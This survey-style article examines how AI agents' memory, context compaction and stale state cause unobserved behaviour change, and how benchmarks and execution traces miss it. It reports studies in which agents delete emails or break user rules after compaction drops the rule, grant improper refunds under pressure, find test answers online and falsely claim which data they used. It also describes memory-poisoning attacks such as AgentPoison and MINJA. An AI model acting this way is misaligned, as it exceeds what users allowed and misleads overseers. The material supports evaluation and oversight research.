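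Memory software can make the problem harder to spot. The researchers repeated the test with three widely used memory frameworks, which automatically choose what to store. These often kept a preference as a general directive and dropped the private context it came from. A reviewer who finds a note that the user prefers the cheapest option cannot tell that the user was talking about holidays.

To look for a mechanism, the researchers studied Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose activations (internal numbers) anyone can inspect. They first instructed it to act on a trait, such as thrift, or on its opposite, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. The difference is a direction in the activations that corresponds to the trait. Next they supplied the memories instead of the instructions, wrote the tool call up to the critical setting, and recorded the activations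 just before the model chose a value. The biased memories had shifted the activations along the same direction as the explicit instruction, and the model's attention to the task text fell. In this model, at least, memories of a user's habits act partly like instructions, which may be why warnings in the prompt and filters for relevance did not fully solve the problem.

### Rules lost in compaction

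Memory usually changes gradually, but compaction can remove an instruction in one step in the middle of a task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act without their approval. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After the harness compacted the history, the user sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

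The summaries had kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%). When the researchers restated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the rule was therefore the main cause, but perhaps not the only one. In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional emails, when the user had asked for suggestions.

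Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks. Each session begins with a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. After some unrelated work, the model gets a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. No model broke a rule when the full history was in context. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect on average. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5.

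The experiment also tested the cause directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of episodes when Chen gave it a summary with the rule removed, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Chen then let one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 episodes for each pair:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
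|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 looked safe on its own because its summaries kept the rule. When it received a summary written by DeepSeek, it broke the rule in about half the episodes. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries can therefore change the agent's behavior substantially, even if the same model still takes the actions.

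A standard safety test would probably miss most of this. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learned the general norms in training and don't need a reminder in the context. The rule's location also matters. In a separate test with three models, compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserved, but violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user and by 45 when it came from memory. The refund agent would keep the 30-day limit in its prompt file, but it might lose an instruction that a manager typed at the start of the session.

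Chen used invented scenarios and a tight limit on summary length. In a test of different limits, violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word summaries, so the headline rate depends heavily on the limit chosen. Wang and colleagues used much longer histories, of about 100,000 tokens, and compaction prompts from existing products. The methods they tested kept 17% of users' constraints on average. But they assembled many of these histories from unrelated conversations, so an early instruction may well look like a leftover from another task. They also tested 126 naturally occurring constraints from software projects, and the best method kept 28.6% of them. In both papers, storing the rules separately and adding them back after each compaction prevented most of the loss.

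### Whether a benchmark score registers the loss

These experiments looked for broken rules, which most benchmarks don't. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how compaction affects ordinary task scores in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran several models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, on three benchmarks whose tasks take hours, and triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted their history 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest threshold, and at most about twice at the highest. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed.

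The agents retained their rules less well. In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The task prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the summary omitted about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The benchmark's score is the share of tests that the rebuilt program passes, so it does not depend on whether the agent still has the rules. In Tallam's terms, $D$ grew with every compaction while $D_{\text{obs}}$, taken from the score, stayed near zero.

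Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to where the information is kept. The goal of a benchmark task doesn't change, and the agent's work so far is on disk, so the agent can read it again after compaction. The rules exist only in the conversation. Real users put much more into the conversation than benchmark tasks do. In recorded sessions between people and coding agents, compaction lost instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as it lost descriptions of what to build.

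The effects of compaction sometimes show up in scores. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context, was tested on PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers. It scored about 0.60 when compaction came late and 0.38 at the lowest compaction threshold. The samples are small, with two runs per setting, three papers and two programs.

An agent that loses a rule behaves differently only when something later in the task conflicts with that rule, so a suite of ordinary cases can easily miss the loss, as it can miss other conditional changes. In the experiments by Chen and by Wang and colleagues, the next message was practically an invitation to break the rule. Salle and colleagues, by contrast, chose their two programs partly because agents cheat less on them, so the lost rules probably had less chance to affect behaviour there.

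Memory software can lose restrictions in a similar way when it consolidates many notes into fewer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which, for 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on its use. According to the resulting notes, the agent has more authority than it was given. Reading the notes might not reveal this, because each one may be accurate in what it does say.

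These cases need not produce an error message, since the summariser still returns a summary and the model still returns an answer. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose comparing what one step of an agent's software outputs with what the next step receives. This could in principle expose a dropped rule, but they have not tested it on such a fault, because the message sent was also the message received in all the dialogues they analysed.

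### Acting on an outdated fact

Some papers use "state drift" for stale-state errors, in which an agent relies on an outdated fact even though the current one is in its context. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that a parcel arrived on 3 May and later corrects this to 13 May. The agent has both messages in its context but counts the 30 days from 3 May. This error has little to do with hidden state. It can occur without any change in the agent between two moments, and any test that includes the right answer will detect it. The same wrong answer would have a different cause if compaction had removed the customer's correction from the context.

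Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, measured how common stale-state errors are when the agent has all the evidence. They put every relevant fact into the prompt for 306 questions about long conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36 incorrectly, and judge models attributed 16 of those failures to stale state, which is 44% of the failures and about 5% of all the questions. On another benchmark, the judges attributed 63.5% of failures on shopping tasks and 19.0% on travel planning to stale state. These shares are upper bounds, since human annotators attributed fewer failures to stale state than the judge models did.

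Fan and colleagues separate stale-state errors, in which a model fails to keep track of which fact in the context is current, from faults in reasoning. Letting the model reason before it answered did not improve its accuracy on a sample of 50 questions. Because these errors concern facts in the context, their frequency does not measure hidden drift, but they can lead to it. If the agent writes the wrong date, 3 May, into its memory, that date becomes persistent state, and the agent may use it in a later conversation that doesn't include the correction.

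### Agents observed over time

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that, in 847 simulated workflows, the share of tasks completed fell from 87.3% to 50.6% as agents drifted, and drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath calls these results projections. They depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how fast deployed agents change.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, followed a deployed agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for micro1, a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches against a nine-part checklist, while the firm's change log recorded three releases that affected the agent's behaviour.

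The average score hardly moved over the five months because the agent improved just as a stricter reviewer joined in May. This second reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between interviews. After adjusting for the difference between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that quality had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

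The largest single rise, of 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. The last release was then seven weeks old, and the log of production changes had no entry that could explain it. A firm that used this log to decide when to re-evaluate would have assumed that nothing had changed.

Zhang and Esposito do not attribute this result to drift in the agent alone, because they cannot determine what changed. The agent's state may have changed because someone altered settings or prompts stored outside the code repository, or because the supplier updated the model without renaming it. But the interviews may have differed too, since the share for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, and the recordings contain no information about the job or the candidate. The April release may also have taken several batches to show its full effect. Some of the critical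 failures that reviewers flagged may have been recording faults, because a second recording could overwrite the first when a candidate reconnected.

The evidence for unexplained movement in the quality score also rests almost entirely on that one step. Once the statistical model accounts for that step, the rest of the series is consistent with an agent that changed only at its releases. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation (with an uncertainty range of one to 21 weeks), the firm could no longer rule out a change as large as the one from its biggest release.

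In a smaller episode in the same study, a reviewer noticed a decline that the checklist missed. The firm had reviewers score a pre-release version of the agent while engineers were rewriting its code for reconnecting dropped calls. The average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in the weeks before the decline to 3.9 at its lowest point, while the nine checklist scores barely moved. Almost all of these ratings came from one reviewer, so a change of reviewer cannot explain the fall. The decline began three weeks before the first logged change to the reconnection code, and its cause remains unclear. The checklist had no item for whatever the reviewer disliked, and the firm has a record of it only because reviewers also rated their overall impression.

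## Which parts of the state do agent benchmarks check?

Public agent benchmarks can miss a change for the same reason as the recruitment firm's checklist, but outsiders can examine them more easily because the tasks and scoring code are often open. Most check the environment state at the end of a task, and some also check parts of the conversation. Few check anything the agent has stored for later use.

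### How a stateful benchmark scores a run

In a stateful benchmark, the agent's actions change a simulated world, such as an airline's bookings. The benchmark software first loads a prepared database and gives the agent its instructions and tools. Often a second language model then plays a customer, and the agent answers the customer and calls tools that read or change the database. When the conversation ends, a scoring program compares the database with a specification of how it should look. This is endpoint-state scoring. If $w_T$ is the environment state at the end of the run and $G$ is the set of acceptable end states, the score is

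$$s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w_T\in G\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent's own state, $x_T$, does not appear in the formula. It can affect the score only through actions that change the environment.

Suppose a test for the refund agent starts with an order for a 60-dollar lamp that was delivered broken 12 days ago. The specification requires one refund of 60 dollars and no other change. An agent that asks for a photo before issuing the refund and one that issues it immediately both leave the database in the same state, so both score 1, regardless of what they write to memory.

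Three benchmarks from 2024 apply this method in different ways. In τ-bench, the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy. Every task starts with a fresh copy of the database and a new conversation. The scoring program compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced, and for some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for facts the customer needed.

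ToolSandbox simulates a phone with contacts, messages, reminders and settings. Each scenario starts from its own prepared state, and some tools work only when a setting allows it, so the agent may have to switch on mobile service before it can send a text. The score depends on what happens during the run as well as the final state, because the designers specify milestones, which are events that must occur, and minefields, which are events that must not.

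AppWorld has agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as email, shopping and payments. Each task starts from a prepared copy of the apps' databases. Test programs compare the databases before and after the run, and fail the agent if it missed a required change or made an unrequested one. For example, an agent that pays the right bill but also deletes a contact would fail.

All three therefore reset the environment between tasks, and none of their scores depends on what an agent keeps for later. The agent also starts fresh on each task, so these benchmarks would not test a deployed agent's memory store.

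Endpoint-state scoring gives the same verdict every time, needs no judge model, and does not penalise an agent for solving a task by an unusual route. It works less well when the correct outcome is that nothing changes. An agent that properly refuses to cancel a booking and one that promises the cancellation but never carries it out both leave the database unchanged.

### What the agent must do and what the score depends on

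*BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) measures task-contract coverage, the share of a task's obligations that the main score observes directly. An obligation is something the benchmark's task or policy requires the agent to do, such as looking up a customer's membership. For two outside benchmarks, Kim and Lee extracted the obligations and froze the list before determining which ones the scoring program observes.

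| Benchmark | Obligations | Observed directly | Task-contract coverage | Explicit reward components observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ3 Airline (50 tasks) | 112 | 20 | 17.9% | 56 of 56 |
| ToolSandbox (129 scenarios) | 268 | 209 | 78.0% | 336 of 336 |
| BTS-AgentBench (89 test episodes) | 1,352 | 1,263 | 93.4% | Not part of the comparison |

τ3 is a later version of τ-bench. Its airline tasks reach only 17.9% on one measure and 100% on the other because the two measures have different denominators. Let $O$ be the set of obligations, $R$ the set of components from which the designers chose to calculate the reward, and $S$ everything the scoring program observes:

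$$C_{\text{task}}=\frac{|O\cap S|}{|O|}, \qquad C_{\text{reward}}=\frac{|R\cap S|}{|R|}$$

Programmers build $S$ from $R$, so $C_{\text{reward}}$ should be 100% unless they forgot a component. It measures whether the scoring program does what its designers specified. $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how closely that specification matches what they told the agent to do. If the refund agent must confirm the customer's identity, ask for a photo, explain its decision and pay the right sum, but the score depends only on the sum, then $C_{\text{reward}}$ is 100% and $C_{\text{task}}$ is 25%.

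Kim and Lee checked that the gap can affect real scores. They wrote six pairs of runs, each with one run that met an obligation and one that broke it, and scored them with the official programs. In one τ3 pair, the agent either refused or agreed to cancel a booking that was not eligible for cancellation. In another, it either looked up the customer's membership or skipped the check. In the third, it either refused or offered insurance that the policy did not allow. Both runs in every τ3 pair scored 1.0. The three ToolSandbox pairs tested what the agent did when it lacked information, such as the user's location. The agent received full marks whether it asked for the location or asserted an answer without asking.

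These pairs prove that such violations can go unscored. They don't show how often agents commit them, since Kim and Lee selected the cases and wrote the runs themselves. The 17.9% counts only obligations that are observed directly, and the other 82% may still affect the score. For example, an agent that never looks up memberships will probably charge some customers the wrong baggage fee. The final database will then be wrong and the agent's score will fall, even though the scoring program doesn't check for the membership lookup.

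The comparison also comes from researchers promoting their own benchmark. Kim and Lee wrote the lists of obligations for both their benchmark and its rivals, using six types for τ3, five for ToolSandbox and 27 for BTS-AgentBench. They warn that the percentages do not compare the accuracy or validity of the scoring programs. Their own percentage is high partly because the same software generates each episode's obligations and the checks that enforce them. Someone else might split the airline policy into more or fewer obligations and get quite a different percentage. The six pairs of runs are more convincing than the ranking because anyone can rerun them.

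In BTS-AgentBench, the agent answers questions about sensor readings from buildings and can only read the data. Because the database never changes, the score depends on the answers, the tool calls and the steps of the conversation. Of 216 failed runs, 123 had passed the check on the final answer.

A final-answer check can miss an agent's use of outdated state. In one type of task, the agent ranks sensors for one month, the user switches to another month, and the agent must then inspect the data quality of the second month's top-ranked sensor. In one run, the user switched from March to February, but the agent inspected March's top-ranked sensor and still passed the final-answer check. This is a stale-state error because the February ranking was in the agent's context. In 28 of 40 failed runs with the relevant calls, the agent inspected a sensor other than the second month's top-ranked one.

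It is less clear whether a user would mind. Two reviewers read a sample of runs without seeing the scoring program's results, and both judged the answers valid in 30 of the 31 runs the program had marked as failed. The first author led the review, and one reviewer interpreted validity narrowly. The finding suggests either that a reader of the conversation cannot see these faults or that the scoring program is stricter than many users would be.

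Task-contract coverage counts obligations within a task, so even a score of 100% would reveal little about agent state. The obligations in BTS-AgentBench include asking for a missing date and naming the sensor behind an answer, but none concerns what the agent stores for a later episode. A developer could therefore score every obligation without checking the memory store.

### Two audits of memory and state

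*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) compares 15 benchmarks on six topics, including memory and state. A benchmark gets 0 if it does not directly test or report the topic, 1 if its tasks may involve the topic but nothing isolates or scores it, and 2 if it scores or annotates the topic directly. A 1 roughly matches what we have called "exercised", and a 2 matches "checked".

Only ToolSandbox received a 2 for memory and state. Ten benchmarks received a 1, including τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified (in which agents fix real software bugs), and four received a 0. Nine of the 15 received a 2 for tool use. Even ToolSandbox's 2 for memory and state mostly concerns the environment. Mazaheri and Mazaheri justify it by the dependencies between ToolSandbox's tools, and they leave memory that lasts across sessions outside their main study. On the definitions used here, none of the 15 has been shown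 to check an agent's persistent memory.

The scores are the two researchers' own judgements, with no independent second rating. Three of the 15 benchmark names in their text differ from those in their table. The counts here follow the table.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri's audit partly conflicts with Kim and Lee's. Mazaheri and Mazaheri give τ-bench a 2 for control decisions, which cover whether the agent acts, asks, refuses, stops, confirms or recovers at the right moment. Kim and Lee found that in τ3 an agent could agree to a forbidden cancellation and get the same score as one that refused. The benchmark versions differ, but the audits more likely conflict because they set different standards. Even if a benchmark makes control decisions central to its tasks and many of them affect the result, its score can still miss some wrong ones. A rating for the whole topic doesn't show which ones.

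Safety benchmarks test memory more often. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test whether agents behave safely. In seven of them, memory and state are a primary risk, meaning one the benchmark was designed to test. Only multi-agent risks were primary in more benchmarks, with nine.

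All seven work in much the same way. The tester plants something malicious, usually in the agent's memory or in the documents it retrieves, and a fixed rule determines whether the agent took a particular prohibited action. The test therefore exercises memory and checks it through its effect on one kind of behaviour. AgentPoison, for example, corrupts fewer than 0.1% of the entries an agent can retrieve. Li and colleagues report that the attack succeeded over 80% of the time and reduced performance on harmless tasks by less than 1%. A test built around the attacker's trigger thus detected a change in memory that an ordinary benchmark of task success would hardly have registered.

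Another of the seven, MINJA, plants records through ordinary user queries, without direct access to the store. It reports separately how often the injection succeeded (98.2%) and how often the attack then worked (76.8%). In some cases the injection succeeded but the attack failed, and an auditor who tested only behaviour would count those cases as safe.

Bad state can also arise without an attacker, as when compaction drops safety rules. Li and colleagues found no benchmark for that loss in their search, which ended in March 2026. The experiments by Chen and by Wang and colleagues have since measured it, but these seven benchmarks still provide little evidence about an agent whose memory deteriorates through normal use.

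Good results on other safety tests are a poor substitute for the missing tests of memory. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks that covered harmful requests, planted instructions and rule-breaking under pressure to meet a target. The four rankings showed no sign of agreement (concordance 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings; $p=0.94$). Four benchmarks is a small sample, and none had memory as its primary risk. Still, if a model's rank on one kind of safety test does not predict its rank on another, there is little reason to expect it to predict how the model handles a corrupted memory.

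The count of seven depends on some judgement. The first author assigned the risk categories, and three language models then reviewed the assignments and suggested corrections. Li and colleagues say the models' 99.1% agreement probably overstates the coding's reliability.

### Letting memory persist and scoring the tasks

Some newer benchmarks let an agent carry memory from one task to another. They can score the effect of that memory on later tasks, the contents of the memory, or both.

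Microsoft designed STATE-Bench to measure the effect. As Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* explains, the benchmark has 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping. Each task has its own prepared database and a simulated customer who reveals details only when asked. A developer runs the tasks without memory, attaches a memory system of any design, and runs them again. The comparison uses four measures:

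- the average share of tasks completed over five runs
- the share of tasks completed in all five runs
- the cost, including turns, unnecessary tool calls and tokens
- a judge model's rating of the customer's experience

For tasks that change the database, a program compares the final database state with the correct one. For tasks mainly about information or procedure, a judge model decides whether the agent followed the expected process. None of the four measures depends directly on the memory's contents. If one memory system stores an outdated refund rule and another stores the current one, their scores will differ only if some task involves that rule.

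The published baseline, GPT-5.1 without memory, completed fewer than half of the tasks reliably, and only about 30% of travel tasks succeeded in all five runs. The average success rate per run was probably higher. If every travel task had the same chance of success, a 79% chance per run would give this result, because $0.79^5\approx 0.3$. Microsoft believes memory should reduce this inconsistency, but the baseline cannot test that because it includes no agent with memory.

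### Scoring what the agent has saved

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ReScopeBench, which scores both the agent's performance on tasks and the notes it saves. The benchmark has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking, medical appointments and server management. An agent works through 16, 24 or 32 tasks in one application. It must discover how the application is organised and what rules apply, and is instructed to save what it learns about the organisation in its memory and the rules in its skills.

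Unannounced changes occur at 26 points across the 18 applications. A folder may move, or a rule or someone's permission may change, while the rest stays the same. Each model works through every series of tasks twice, once keeping its notes and once with the notes cleared after each task. Tool calls use up a limited budget, so an agent cannot rediscover everything each time.

Huang and colleagues use an example to explain why they do not rely on task scores. Suppose a delivery folder moves but the delivery policy stays the same. One agent corrects the path in its notes. A second finds the new folder and completes the task but leaves the old path in its notes. A third rewrites its notes and accidentally deletes part of the policy. All three can get the same score on that task, but the second and third start the next task with faulty notes.

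To tell them apart, Huang and colleagues save a copy of the memory and skills after every task. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, compares the copy with a private inventory of claims that are currently true of the application. A claim counts as recorded only if the notes pass every check for it. The judge sees all the saved notes, so an agent isn't penalized for filing a rule in the wrong place.

Two further measures track what happens after a change. Update coverage is the share of new claims that the notes contain after the first affected task. Recovery timeliness measures how soon the notes contain all the new claims together with the old ones that are still valid and that the agent had already recorded. If there are $L$ tasks before the next change or the end, and the notes are first fully correct after task $\tau$, then

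$$RT=100\cdot\frac{L-\tau+1}{L}$$

An agent whose notes become correct after the third of eight tasks scores 75, and one whose notes never become correct scores 0. The measure stops at the first success, so the first agent would still score 75 if it later made its notes incorrect.

Huang and colleagues tested 20 models in the same harness. All figures in this selection are on a scale from 0 to 100.

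| Model | Task score, notes cleared | Task score, notes kept | Organisation recorded | Rules recorded | Update coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 70.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 60.9 | 55.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 47.8 | 33.2 | 12.9 |

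Keeping notes raised every model's task score and roughly tripled it for the strongest models. Part of this gain comes from the tight budgets, because working without notes uses more of the budget. The environment carries over from task to task with or without notes, so an early mistake can make later tasks harder.

The agents were much slower to correct their notes than to use them. No model recorded more than 38% of the required updates after the first affected task. Some of the missing updates were to facts the agent had never known, so Huang and colleagues also followed 487 cases in which the agent had recorded the old version correctly. In these cases, the notes contained 21% of the replacement content after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. The agents rarely damaged good notes, and the share of still-valid content in the notes stayed at around 90% throughout. Some agents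 may have missed updates because they had not yet come across the evidence they needed.

In the series with 24 tasks, the average task score dropped at task 9 and again at task 17, but the scores alone would not have revealed which part of the notes was out of date. At task 9, the share of correctly recorded facts about organisation fell by 19 points, while the share of correctly recorded rules hardly changed. At task 17, the share for rules fell by 16 points, while the share for organisation hardly changed. GPT-5.4 had a different mismatch between notes and scores, recording nearly half of the facts about organisation but rarely completing a task with them. An activity log would not have revealed the outdated part either, since GPT-5.5 interacted more when a change occurred but tried to write to its memory or skills slightly less often than before.

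These results come from one run per model, application and condition, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The model used as the judge was also one of the models tested, and it came third on the combined average. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, EvoArena, that also examines what agents save, by looking for evidence of a user's preferences in memory. ReScopeBench adds a distinction between notes that a change makes outdated and notes that remain valid after the same change.

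ReScopeBench records, exercises and checks the memory store and the skills, which is more than the other benchmarks here do. But its judge checks the notes only for the correct claims in the inventory, so a harmful note on a subject outside the inventory probably wouldn't lower the agent's score unless it also spoiled a task. The refund agent's note about the customer who never needs to send a photo is an example. The shop could write an inventory of its refund rules and find them all correctly recorded, even though the notes also contained the exemption.

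## What do execution traces leave out?

ReScopeBench's judge can check an agent's notes only against an inventory that someone wrote beforehand. Searching a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results, doesn't require an inventory. For example, if a shop suspects in June that its refund agent has stopped asking for photos, staff can search April's traces for the first claim it paid without one, even though nobody thought to score this in April. But if the agent skipped the photo because of a note exempting the customer, staff can find that cause only if the traces include the note, and many would not.

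### What a typical trace holds

The closest thing to a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report on their own operation. It divides a trace into spans, each of which records one operation with a start, an end and a list of attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual arrangement for an agent, using the Copilot assistant in the code editor VS Code. One span covers the whole request, with a separate span beneath it for each model call and each tool the agent ran. The attributes of a model call include the model's name, the number of tokens in and out, and the reason the model stopped.

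Execution traces leave out the text of prompts and tool arguments unless someone switches on content capture, because that text can contain sensitive data. For a claim about a broken lamp, the refund agent's default trace would show that the agent looked up an order, paid a refund and wrote to the customer, and how long each step took. It would not show the refund amount, because that is an argument of the refund tool.

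Whether the format covers memory depends on its version. An older page, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, lists eight operations, including running a tool and retrieving documents, but none for reading or writing memory. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved this part of the standard to a separate repository in June 2026, and the current version defines memory operations. On 21 August the repository still labelled the conventions as in development and had no official release.

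Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation of a commercial tracing product, lists seven memory operations. An agent can create, update, delete or search records, create or update a record in one operation, and create or delete a whole store. The attributes identify the store and the record, and hold the search query. The application has to supply the record's text in a separate attribute. If it doesn't, Latitude shows that the record changed but displays "Content not captured" in place of the text.

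A shop can now log memory in a shared format, but only if its software records each operation as a span. The spans describe operations on the memory store, not its full contents. To work out what the memory contained on 3 May, the staff need a copy from the day logging began and every write from then until 3 May. If a colleague corrects a note directly in the database, no span records the correction, and any later reconstruction is wrong.

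For the refund agent's eight state variables, a trace in this format would hold roughly the following:

| State variable | Default trace | Added by content capture | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt file | Nothing | The instructions sent to the model | Who edited the file, and when |
| Tools | Which tools the agent called | Descriptions, arguments, results | The code behind the tools |
| Skills | At most, that the agent opened a file | The text of the skills it opened | Skills it did not open |
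| Memory store | Reads and writes, if the software reports them | The text of those records, if the software sends it | Records the agent did not touch |
| Compaction summaries | Nothing | The summary, as part of the next input | Little, if the trace also holds the earlier inputs |
| Retrieval index | That a search took place | The items that reached the model | The rest of the index and its ranking |
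| Permissions | Nothing | Indirect signs, such as a refused action | The rules in force |
| Model version | The name requested and the name returned | Nothing more | A change behind an unchanged name |

A trace's contents also depend on where it is recorded and which product is used. Wang, writing for a company that sells a gateway (a server through which a firm routes its model calls), points out that a gateway does not record retrieval or tool work inside the application. OpenTelemetry reports that Copilot exports full traces, OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code's support for traces is still in beta.

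### What a trace adds to a score

Even an incomplete trace can correct a misleading score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a benchmark score justifies deploying an agent only if the score reflects what the agent can do, the ability carries over to real use, and the agent does not cause harm on the way to a correct result. A pass or fail cannot confirm any of these. Some agents passed security tests by finding the answers in blog posts, and a scoring bug in one set of tasks lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%.

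Their main case is the airline part of τ-bench. They took logs from 13 models on its 50 tasks and looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger models failed relatively often. Failures by stronger models are suspicious because an agent that follows the written policy closely will fail if the answer key contradicts it. Judge models then read the prompt, log, submission and answer key, but not the official result, and decided whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked these verdicts by hand.

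They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that were inconsistent with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent would complete in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The removed half must have averaged about 1.6%, since $(40.0+1.6)/2=20.8$. A reader who saw only the original score would have blamed the agents for failing tasks that were almost impossible to complete consistently.

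The size of this correction is less certain than the faults themselves. The search started from tasks with very low success rates, so it was less likely to find faulty tasks that agents passed undeservedly. Removing just the hard tasks can only raise the average. However, after finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that another group had found many of the same faults in 2025. Kim and Lee's pairs of runs show that scoring errors in this family of benchmarks can also inflate scores.

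The logs also show differences between failures that the score counts the same way. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to press for an exception to the policy. A judge model searched the logs of these tasks for agents that gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Both models are now old, but a business whose customers press for exceptions would want to know this before choosing between them.

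Judge models make mistakes when they read logs, so someone has to evaluate them too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a log for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that people can check a sample of the judge's labels. This is convincing for a question such as whether an agent paid a refund against the policy, because the log contains everything the judge needs. It is less convincing for a question about the agent's internal state, because a judge can't find a cause that isn't in the log.

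They partly anticipate this problem. One of their principles is to check that the log includes the essential parts of the run, such as the complete instructions if the question is whether an agent cheated. They add that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent received, because the instructions may come from the benchmark, the harness and the model provider. Their list of inputs to log includes the task, the harness configuration and any system prompt. It does not mention a memory store filled by earlier tasks, though the τ-bench case would not have needed one because each task starts fresh.

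*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, likewise says that the analyst must establish the setting of a run separately. In its example, agents attempt 40 hacking challenges, and the analyst needs to know which tools their environment offered and that nobody had explicitly told them this was a test. For a deployed agent, the analyst would also need to know what its memory contained at the time.

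### References with no logged read

A trace can record every read an agent makes without showing what the agent relied on at a given step. Khan (2026) measured this gap in *S-Bus* while building software to stop several agents from using outdated shared information. The agents share pieces of text, called shards, on a server that logs which version of each shard an agent fetches. When the agent saves its work, the server checks whether any of those shards have changed since the agent fetched them.

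In Khan's example, four agents repair a fault in a web framework. Two of them read version 3 of a description of the database. A third then replaces it with version 4, which describes a different kind of database. When the agent writing a migration script tries to save the script, the server finds version 3 in the agent's reading log, rejects the script and makes the agent read the description again. If the agent had used the description without a logged read, the server would have had nothing to compare and would have accepted a script for the wrong database.

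How often this could happen depends on what counts as the relevant log. On Khan's main workload, with GPT-4o-mini agents, 73.9% of references to shared state had no logged read within the same step. Most of these references probably involve no secret channel. An agent that fetched the database description three steps earlier still has it in context and can refer to it without fetching it again. When Khan let the log accumulate over the whole session, it covered 99.8% of the references that the agents reported.

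The second percentage has its own problem, because agents reported using shards that they had not used. The rate of these false claims was 32% according to a judge model and 49% according to a human annotator. Khan concludes that the log covers less than 70% of genuine reads, which seems to come from multiplying 99.8% by the 68% of claims that the judge model classed as genuine. But false claims have to be removed from the total as well as from the logged references. If 68 of 100 reported references are genuine and the log covers 99.8 of the 100, it must cover nearly all of the 68. The figure of under 70% is better understood as the share of reported references that are both genuine and logged. Neither percentage includes shards that influenced an agent but went unreported.

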